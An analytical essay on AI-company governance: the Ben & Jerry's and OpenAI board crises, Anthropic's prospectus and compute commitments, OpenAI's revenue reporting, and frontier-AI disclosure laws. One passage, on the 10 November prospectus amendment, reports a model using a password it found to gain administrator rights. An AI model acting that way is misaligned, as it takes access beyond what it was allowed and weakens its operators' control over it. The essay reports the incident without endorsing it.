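By then Unilever had settled with Zinger. In June 2022 it gave Zinger the rights to the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name, so Zinger no longer needed the licence that the directors had tried to let run out.

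### How the directors lost their seats

The independent directors sued Unilever and won some concessions in a settlement that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with its consent. It later added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise benefit them. But Unilever rejected the first groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking their public statements.

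Unilever's control of funding helped it in the dispute. In 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been receiving about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit. The new owner still says it is "firmly committed" to funding the foundation (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*).

That owner is the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever spun off in December 2025. During the spin-off, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served. The limit removed Mittal and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving no independent directors by late January 2026.

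The former directors are challenging these changes in court. In August a federal judge threw out most of their case but let claims about payments and governance continue, with Magnum replacing Unilever as defendant (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). Magnum alleges that Mittal was "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*). Cohen, the co-founder, sees the issue as whether the company will still "take stands that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

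### What the fight cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the 2021 announcement, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. They acknowledge that Unilever also published disappointing results that week. The headline of the article they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices.

Gioino gives a larger figure, $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But those months include January 2022, when many shareholders were angry about Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drug maker GSK's consumer health business. The failed bid also helps explain why Jope announced his retirement later that year. The boycott plainly drove away some investors, led to a good deal of legal expense and took up much of Unilever's managers' time, but neither figure shows how much of the fall in the share price the boycott caused.

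### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the business. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion but could not elect a director. Four of the board's six members could outvote the other two, chief executive Sam Altman and chair Greg Brockman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a scientist at RAND; and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive.

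| Date | Move | What gave it force |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November | The four dismiss Altman, and Brockman resigns | The board's legal right to choose the chief executive |
| 18–19 November | Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors press for Altman's return | Money OpenAI needed, including a planned purchase of employees' shares |
| 19 November | The board refuses and appoints an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief | The same legal right |
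| 19–20 November | Microsoft hires Altman and Brockman and offers jobs to all their colleagues | Cash and computing power |
| 20 November | About 700 of 770 employees threaten to follow them unless the board resigns | Skills that OpenAI could not replace |
| 21 November | The board takes Altman back, and all its members except D'Angelo agree to leave | |

The directors had the authority to decide who ran OpenAI, but nobody had to challenge it in court because the directors could not make anyone stay and work there. When a senior manager told them it could not be their duty to let the company collapse, one director replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That may have been a correct reading of the mission, but it was a poor way to persuade people whose jobs and savings were at stake.

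Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports testimony that the directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "not excited" by the idea. On 20 November he signed the employees' letter demanding that his own board resign.

### A breakdown of trust

Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety. Early press accounts had described it as a fight between people who feared AI and people who wanted to sell it. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders cannot check its evidence.

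In 2026, several of those involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and their testimony mostly supports the review. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had written the board a 52-page document accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner cited a pattern rather than a single cause, involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

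Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and blamed "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

Trust and safety are hard to separate in this case, because a part-time board learns about dangerous models mainly from the chief executive. Directors who do not believe what they hear cannot oversee safety or anything else. Sutskever testified in court that Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe artificial general intelligence. The directors were therefore not necessarily ignoring their mission, but the review's finding does mean that they were not trying to stop a dangerous product, so the crisis did not test whether guardians can do that.

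Sutskever said he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He also owned shares in it, worth about $7 billion by May 2026. His stake doesn't prove why he changed sides, but it shows how much a guardian who owns shares can stand to lose.

### Fried and Reiter's argument, step by step

Fried and Reiter call the combination of harm to investors and harm to the mission "double trouble". Their argument runs as follows:

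1. A mission such as benefiting humanity is open-ended, so a company cannot design rewards that make guardians pursue it well.
2. Investors cannot replace the guardians, so guardians do not answer to the people who pay for their mistakes.
3. People with great power, no suitable incentives and no accountability may harm the investors and the mission at once.
4. This happened at both of the companies where investors had no way to dismiss the guardians.
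5. Directors who answered to people with money at stake would probably have avoided both crises.

They conclude that a company with guardians should also have a removal clause, as Anthropic does, and predict that few companies will install guardians without one. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes, though that doesn't weaken their argument.

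The first step seems right, as the dispute over what counted as Ben & Jerry's mission illustrates. The second is true in law but much less so in practice. OpenAI's staff and investors forced out most of the board in under five days, though they had no legal power to do so. Magnum removed the Ben & Jerry's directors by rewriting the bylaws. Fried and Reiter reply that everyone had treated those directors as irremovable for more than four years before the removal, and that a court may yet reverse it. Even so, neither group could keep its power once the owner or the workforce was determined to end it.

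The evidence for the fourth step is thin. Fried and Reiter count only three companies with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with investors' interests. Two have had a crisis, and the third, Anthropic, has not. Even if only half of all arrangements without a removal clause were bound to end badly, there would be a one in four chance that both of two such arrangements did. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years without an open conflict. Fried and Reiter claim only that investors would be unwise to ignore the record, not that guardians always fail.

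Fried and Reiter acknowledge that OpenAI's directors may simply have disliked Altman, and that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have been pursuing personal politics. They answer that the damage was the same whatever the motive, which is fair as far as investors are concerned. But showing that guardians achieved the opposite of what they wanted requires knowing what they wanted. If OpenAI's directors wanted an honest chief executive, they failed when Altman returned, but keeping the same chief executive is not the opposite of what they wanted.

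### If there had been no guardians

The fifth step depends on a comparison with what would have happened without independent directors, which nobody can observe. Ben & Jerry's would presumably have renewed Zinger's licence, and the ice cream would still be on sale in the same places. The directors made those sales harder to stop later, but they won some money for Palestinian farmers. That is a bad result by their own standards, though not much worse than if there had been no independent directors.

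At OpenAI, too, Altman would have remained chief executive if the company had never had a nonprofit board. Fried and Reiter point out that OpenAI lost its most safety-minded directors in the crisis, which may also have hastened the departure of Sutskever and Murati, who both started competing companies. Those are losses compared with October 2023, but an ordinary company might never have appointed those directors. It would also have had no charity for the attorneys general to protect in 2025, and so probably no committee with the power to halt a release.

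Investors narrowly avoided disaster. The deal to buy employees' shares went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

The case for a removal clause also rests on the hopeful assumption that investors would not use it when humanity was really in danger. Fried and Reiter expect investors to hold back, partly for fear of public criticism. But companies appoint guardians because they doubt that investors will behave well in that situation. Investors may not recognize at the time a danger that seems obvious afterwards, and may think a cautious board is wasting money.

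### When the staff own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the same crisis to support the opposite prediction. Drift here means that a company gradually gives up its social purpose under commercial pressure. The usual remedy is to weaken shareholders. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this, but then gave large stakes to "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers of computing power who have far more power than ordinary shareholders. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

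Shares also change what employees want. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rushed release has an 80% chance of doubling a company's value and a 20% chance of destroying it. An engineer who has only a salary gains nothing from success and has a 20% chance of losing her job, so she prefers caution. If she also owns $5 million of shares, they would be worth $8 million on average after the release. Another developer would probably hire her within weeks if the company failed, so she has reason to favor the release.

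OpenAI's staff had this kind of stake in November 2023. They were waiting to sell some of their shares, and after the board dismissed Altman, investors began to pull out of the sale and considered valuing the company's equity at zero. This fits the chapter's admittedly speculative account. But the employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, under pressure from colleagues, or in anger at a board that never told them in detail what he had done. A better explanation from the directors might have split the staff, whatever their shares were worth.

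One way the chapter considers to weaken the incentive is that a company could give employees more shares if it met safety goals over, say, three years. But whoever measured safety would then control everyone's pay, and some dangers take longer than three years to appear. An outside body such as Anthropic's trust might be the best judge.

A company could also pay staff in cash and raise the money through loans tied to its mission. One kind would not have to be repaid if the company met its social goals. Another would carry low interest but turn into shares if the company abandoned its mission, diluting the other owners' stakes. Finding enough lenders willing to accept such terms would be difficult.

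The two predictions are more compatible than they seem. Fried and Reiter themselves doubt that OpenAI's guardians will overreach again soon. The new directors know that the staff could leave, that rivals have caught up, and that the foundation's grants depend on the company's profits. When guardians overreach and lose, their successors may well intervene too little.

The remedies conflict, however. A removal clause makes guardians more cautious about opposing the company, which reduces the risk that they act recklessly but increases the risk that the company drifts from its mission. At Anthropic, the founders and employees together now appear able to remove the trust, and employees are among the chapter's main concerns.

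### Warning signs at other companies

Both companies had weaknesses that outsiders might have spotted before the crisis. Someone judging another company could ask:

- Do the documents give the same decision to two different people? It helps to pick a few likely disputes, such as a delayed release or a contract with a foreign army, and look up who decides each one.
- Can the guardians act, or only forbid? The Ben & Jerry's directors did not control the company's budget, its staff or even its website. Guardians need their own money, their own lawyers and a right to publish their views.
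- Do the guardians depend on the chief executive for information? OpenAI's board reportedly learned about the launch of ChatGPT only after it had happened.
- Are employees about to sell shares, and could one supplier hire them all? Guardians are weakest at that moment, even if their legal powers have not changed.
- Have the guardians ever used a small power in public? A board that goes straight from silence to a boycott or a dismissal surprises everyone whose support it needs. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are a better sign than a spotless record of agreement.
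- Does a guardian have another interest in the outcome? Mittal ran a nonprofit that received money from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, of which she was also a trustee.
- If the guardians can dismiss the chief executive, do they have a successor and an explanation ready? OpenAI's board appointed two interim chiefs in three days, and the first of them signed the letter calling for its resignation.

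## Financial disclosure with and without a stock listing

Several of those warning signs appear in contracts and accounts that a private company does not have to publish. When Anthropic listed, it had to publish a prospectus of more than 300 pages and 33 exhibits. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks and its suppliers. A company can take on most of a listed company's reporting duties without listing its shares, although few do so by choice.

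### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the prospectus. The company made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, between April and June. For the half-year, it had an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, came from loans and similar contracts that the holders could convert into shares. As Anthropic became more valuable, so did the shares it would have to hand over, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss.

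Two companies can also value the same financial instrument differently. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings. On 30 September Amazon held all of Anthropic's outstanding convertible notes, which Amazon valued at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion. Some gap is normal, since a borrower's figure reflects its own credit, but this gap of $15.7 billion was more than three times Anthropic's revenue for 2025. Outsiders could find the gap only because both companies file accounts.

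### Bills from suppliers, and loans to pay them

Before Anthropic filed its IPO prospectus, outsiders often couldn't tell whether a developer's announced computing deals were minimum payments or upper limits. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, used the prospectus to identify which of Anthropic's deals were which. A week later, Anthropic raised the minimum for its Google deal from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

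| Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to spend | How it can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, through July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, through April 2036 | If Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, through May 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for some capacity it never delivers |
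| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic may end up paying much less than the headline figure of $120.5 billion for its deal with SpaceXAI. But the deal is riskier than that figure suggests, because SpaceXAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, which develops competing models, and can cut Anthropic off at three months' notice from next spring.

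Zinner reports that Anthropic's commitments in the final prospectus came to roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September. Anthropic's cash and the money from its share sales together come to more than three times that first-year amount.

Some suppliers also lend to Anthropic, on terms that can create the pressure its governance is supposed to resist. Google's remaining offer of $10 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the revenue targets, but if Anthropic misses one, Google can defer the money. If Anthropic held back a profitable model for safety reasons and its revenue fell short, it could lose access to that money just when it needed it. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones.

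Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent for its chips. According to Rijo, the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and Anthropic adds the interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. This eases the pressure on Anthropic now but increases it later, when the larger debt comes due.

### What Anthropic left out or left vague

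Anthropic redacted the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on. SEC rules let a company withhold contract terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material. Anthropic used the same rule to withhold the price of its chips and Amazon's capacity milestones. Competitors would like to know these numbers, but without the revenue targets, outsiders cannot judge how long a safety delay could last before Google had the right to withhold its money.

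Other gaps come from legal definitions. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares have no votes. The prospectus defines main holders and related persons by their voting shares, so the sections meant to reveal insiders' dealings omit the company's largest relationships. Its contracts with the two companies appear elsewhere in the document.

A reader may also need other companies' filings. Cape Fear Advisors counted 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and data-centre hosts, and in only four of them did both sides name each other in their 2026 filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company, but does not name it in its prospectus. Akamai disclosed the deal because $1.66 billion a year is 39% of its revenue. Alphabet's contract is much larger but is only about 4% of Alphabet's revenue, and Alphabet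 refers to Anthropic as "a private company".

The first version of the prospectus also had no results for July to September, which led some people to accuse Anthropic of hiding a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, since the company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended and later versions included figures up to 30 September. Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that the prospectus only briefly mentions existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, and mostly presents models with unwanted goals as an ordinary engineering problem.

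### Why the warnings are so long

虎嗅 counts nine safety warnings in the prospectus, six of them about AI itself. Their subjects include weapons, cyberattacks, models acting on their own and AI that improves AI. The warnings appear among dozens of pages of other risks, many of which could apply to any technology company.

The law gives companies good reason to write this way. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or left out a material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the difference between the price they paid (capped at the offering price) and either the shares' value when they sue or the price they sold them for. In Anthropic's offering, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83. If the price fell to $60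 after an omission came to light, the claims could reach about $26 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause.

An extra warning, by contrast, has almost no downside. American law also protects companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful cautions, although Congress excluded initial public offerings from that protection. A lawyer who is unsure whether to mention a risk will therefore nearly always include it. Since 2020, the SEC has tried to discourage this by requiring companies to group generic risks under a separate heading and to summarise their risk factors if these run past 15 pages.

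A long disclosure doesn't protect a company that warns something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, which had warned of possible privacy failures after its staff had discovered one in its social network Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. Cases like this push companies to correct their warnings, and Anthropic corrected an important one twice in about two weeks.

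### A safety threshold in a share prospectus

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company reaches it if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the gain, as opposed to more staff or more computing power. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, followed what Anthropic told investors about this:

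| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It had failed to identify one in time before, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build |

Anthropic disclosed in the second amendment to its share prospectus that it expected AI to double the speed of its research. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in a technical report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the one in the prospectus depends on future models.

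梁 (2026), in *Anthropic最新招股书改了10个地方，更像恐怖小说了*, compared the amendment of 10 November with the previous version and found that Anthropic now also disclosed a case in which a model had used a password it found to gain administrator rights. Some changes were less useful, such as replacing "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", in many places. Anthropic did this after the president ordered federal agencies to use the new term, although the order didn't apply to Anthropic.

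Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much it expected them to speed up its research, or when. It also kept its forecasts out of the public version of an assessment by the outside evaluator METR, saying such details could help competitors. The public can therefore see Anthropic's conclusion but not much of the evidence for it.

Still, this is the best example so far of a listing making a safety judgement public. Anthropic probably disclosed it because faster research affects the company's profits and exposure to regulation, so a reasonable investor would want to know. The prospectus might have omitted a danger that fell entirely on other people.

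### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus, writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (quoted in Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). It still had no public filing on 14 November, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). If OpenAI waits as long as the rules allow, the public may first see its full accounts only a few weeks before the shares go on sale.

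In the meantime, even OpenAI's revenue is uncertain. In late September the press reported that it had reached $70 billion a year. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) traces that figure to OpenAI. Less than two weeks later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, the Financial Times found a figure close to $50 billion in documents for OpenAI's backers.

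*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) reports that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so the lower figure does not mean the business had shrunk. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes on $20 to OpenAI (both figures are invented). OpenAI's revenue from the sale is $100 if it counts the full price and $20 if it counts only its share. Under American accounting rules, a seller counts the full price if it controls the service before the customer receives it, and otherwise counts only its own share. Two developers with similar sales can therefore correctly report very different revenue.

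Both OpenAI figures were also "annualised", which usually means the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve. No auditor checks such a number. A listed company can publish one too, but under SEC guidance it should explain the calculation and disclose any change of method. Readers can also compare a listed company's number with audited revenue a few months later, which readers of the September reports could not do.

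OpenAI was trying to raise up to $30 billion at the time. Laws against fraud also cover private share sales, so its investors had some protection. The public learned of the lower figure only because the Financial Times obtained private documents.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 came out in a similar way, through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors reports revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Nearly half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Someone judging OpenAI's independence needs this kind of information, but OpenAI had no duty to publish it.

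Leaks also leave out the contract terms. AIStockWire counts $730 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. It could classify about $442 billion of Anthropic's total as non-cancellable and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. The non-cancellable part includes deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that Anthropic could still leave after a serious breach. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no public cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI could save by slowing down.

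### Making an unlisted company report

American law requires some unlisted companies to file the same periodic reports as listed ones. A company must file if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of its shares has at least 2,000 holders, or at least 500 who are not accredited investors. Accredited investors are mainly wealthy people and institutions. Before 2012 the threshold was 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google and Facebook to go public.

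Large private companies can now easily stay under the limit. Employees who received their shares as pay generally don't count, and a fund usually counts as one holder however many investors it has. A developer can therefore have thousands of shareholding employees, raise more than $100 billion in a single round and still not have to publish accounts. In 2021 Allison Herren Lee, then an SEC commissioner, suggested counting the investors behind such funds. Congress could also base the disclosure duty on a company's value or the amount it has raised, which would make the duty harder to avoid.

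A company below the limit can register voluntarily by filing Form 10, without selling any shares. It then has to report like any other registered company. But if it has fewer than 300 holders of record, it can end the registration by filing a short notice, so the choice may not be permanent.

A company that sells registered bonds must also file public financial reports, even if its stock is not listed. Toys "R" Us filed annual and quarterly reports for more than a decade after private investment firms bought it in 2005, because the public still held some of its debt. Bondholders have no say over directors as long as the company makes its debt payments, but they can impose conditions on borrowing and profit. Debt can also threaten a company's survival, and it contributed to the Toys "R" Us bankruptcy in 2017. A company can avoid registration by selling its bonds privately to large institutions,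 which lets it keep its finances secret.

In Britain, nearly every limited company must file yearly accounts with a public registry, Companies House, in exchange for its owners' limited liability. Small companies can file very little, but large ones must publish full audited accounts and a report on their strategy and main risks. Private companies have nine months after their financial year ends to file, and anyone can read the filings for free.

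These accounts have disclosed figures for DeepMind that its American parent, Alphabet, did not report separately. DeepMind's British company lost £477 million in 2019, and its parent group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. In 2020, DeepMind's revenue tripled to £826 million and it made a profit, but nearly all of that revenue came from other Alphabet companies. Readers could see that DeepMind depended almost entirely on Alphabet's continued support. British law doesn't cover the whole of an American group, though, so OpenAI's British subsidiary has to report only its own finances.

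A company can promise in its charter to publish audited accounts and its largest contracts. The promise could cover more than the SEC requires, such as the share of computing power used for safety research. Delaware's rules on benefit reports show that such a promise may achieve little if no outsider can enforce it. A stronger version would let a trust or an attorney general sue for the accounts and would require their consent to any change to the promise. It would also specify the accounting rules, so that the company couldn't switch between two ways of counting its sales.

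### A supermarket that reports but doesn't list

Employees and the founding family own Publix, a supermarket chain in the southeastern United States, and its shares do not trade on any exchange. Because it has far more than 2,000 shareholders, it has registered its stock with the SEC. It files annual and quarterly reports, prompt notices of important events, and a yearly statement of its top executives' pay, so the public can learn about as much about it as about a listed supermarket chain.

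Investors have much less power over Publix, which sells shares only to its employees and directors. Shareholders who want to sell must first offer their shares to the company, so a hostile bidder or an activist fund can't simply buy a large stake. The board sets the share price several times a year, drawing on an independent valuation.

In 2022 Publix's profit fell from $4.4 billion to $2.9 billion, largely because its investments lost value. It had to publish that figure like any listed company, but no trader could respond by selling off the stock. The stock market still affects Publix's valuation, which takes into account the share prices of comparable companies, so a crash in supermarket shares would lower the value of employees' savings.

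An AI developer could adopt the reporting part of this arrangement now. OpenAI, for example, could voluntarily register its shares and keep its current restrictions on selling them. Its investors and the public would get better information, but competitors would learn more about its costs.

Publix's financing is harder to copy. Publix pays for new stores out of its profits and has little need to borrow, while a leading AI developer needs more money than its employees could supply. The developer would depend on outside investors for each new round, and regular financial reports would give them better grounds for refusing. Publix is also a weak model for accountability, because its employees own much of the company but their managers control their careers.

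### Does reporting every quarter cut investment?

Requiring a company to publish accounts every quarter may strengthen the short-term pressure that Stein described, because a project that pays off in nine months lowers at least two sets of results before it raises any. But investors who hear from a company only twice a year may react more strongly each time.

The strongest evidence against frequent reports comes from the United States, where companies moved from yearly to half-yearly and then to quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, 2018) compared companies that had begun to report more often with similar ones whose schedule had not changed. Investment fell substantially at the companies that reported more often. Their efficiency and sales growth later declined,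 which suggests that managers had cut good projects and not just waste.

The study measured spending on fixed assets such as factories. That is a slightly awkward fit for Stein's model, which predicts that managers will mainly cut spending that investors can't see. The data are also more than fifty years old. Investors then had few other sources of information, so a new report may have mattered more to them than it would today.

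Britain required listed companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. In *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found no clear change in companies' investment or research spending when the rule began or ended. While it was in force, more companies began to forecast their sales or profits, and more analysts followed them. By the end of 2015, fewer than a tenth of companies had stopped publishing quarterly updates.

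The two results conflict less than they seem to. The British rule required so little that many companies met it with a few paragraphs and no full accounts, so it may have been too mild to change anyone's behaviour. The British case is still the better guide to what would happen if the United States relaxed its rules now. Most large companies would probably keep reporting quarterly, and those that stopped would probably not invest much more.

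In spring 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year on a new form instead of every quarter (Sagalow, 2026, *Should advisors even care if SEC green-lights semiannual reporting?*). The United States required half-yearly reports from 1955 until it adopted quarterly ones in 1970. *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back* (Persson, 2026) presents that period as a warning.

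The CFA Institute, which represents investment professionals, and two organisations for financial advisers warned that the proposal would widen the gap between well-informed investors and everyone else, according to Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*. The SEC received more than 200,000 comments, 99% of them against the proposal, according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). The SEC's chairman said the comments reflected a misunderstanding. Keep It Quarterly is a campaign that urges people to send such comments, so the percentage is weak evidence of what investors in general think. In a survey, 62% of investors opposed the proposal, according to Sagalow (2026), in *62% of investors oppose SEC proposal to reduce public company quarterly reports*. In August the campaign expected the SEC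 to go ahead with the change, which was still only a proposal in September.

An AI developer's revenue growth can change a lot within six months. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by about 45% from the second to the third. Outsiders would have missed this slowdown with half-yearly reports, because they would have seen one total for January to June and nothing more until early 2027. Quarterly results can also add to market pressure. Mowshowitz notes that prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% when the third-quarter results came out.

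A developer could reduce that pressure without disclosing less by filing quarterly accounts but declining to forecast its profits, as Google has done since it listed in 2004. Analysts will still make forecasts, but managers have less reason to cut a safety team to meet a profit target if they haven't promised one. The case for quarterly reports is stronger than usual at a company like Anthropic, whose public shareholders can't replace the board, because the accounts are one of the few ways those shareholders can monitor the people in charge.

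## Safety disclosure and outside checks

Quarterly accounts show how an AI developer earns and spends its money, but the developer has to disclose a failed safety test in its securities filings only if investors would care about it. California, New York and the European Union have written separate rules on what developers must disclose about the dangers of their models. These rules apply to OpenAI, which is unlisted, as much as to Anthropic, and no founder, shareholder or trustee can waive them. But most of the information comes from the developers, so its value depends on whether outsiders can check it.

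### The rules in California, New York and Europe

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state law aimed at the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to follow California's law more closely. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Developers that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way.

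Longterm Wiki's *SB 53* gives the Californian thresholds, deadlines and penalty in this table:

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have over $500 million in yearly revenue; smaller ones have lighter duties | Much the same group | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 calculations |
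| What the public gets | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Summaries of both, where they help to reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Incident reports; summaries of the risks of models in use inside the company | Incident reports and other filings with a new state office | The full framework, full model reports and incident reports |
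| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A European fine of 3% of its 2025 revenue would have been about $138 million. A listed company that makes a false safety statement in America may lose more from the shareholder lawsuit that follows than from the fine.

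Much of the most useful information is not public. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' reports from California's public records law, according to the bill's official digest on CalMatters. Starting in 2027, the state will publish a yearly summary that does not name companies.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a federal law to override them. The order did not overturn any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. A developer that wants to keep its reporting duties even if the state laws are overturned could write them into its charter.

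The federal government has also asked AI companies for pledges. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Such a pledge lets each company choose its evaluator and decide what the evaluator may see.

### A number just below two

A developer can tell the truth and still give readers the wrong impression. In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document. The company had to state in it whether AI had doubled the pace of its research, because its Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold.

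*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public wording with a private version that Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

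METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the number was and how unsure the company felt. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

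METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's previous report, from February, finding that the same section did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. Few readers outside the company could have criticized the survey with confidence, because that required knowing how Anthropic ran it.

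### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

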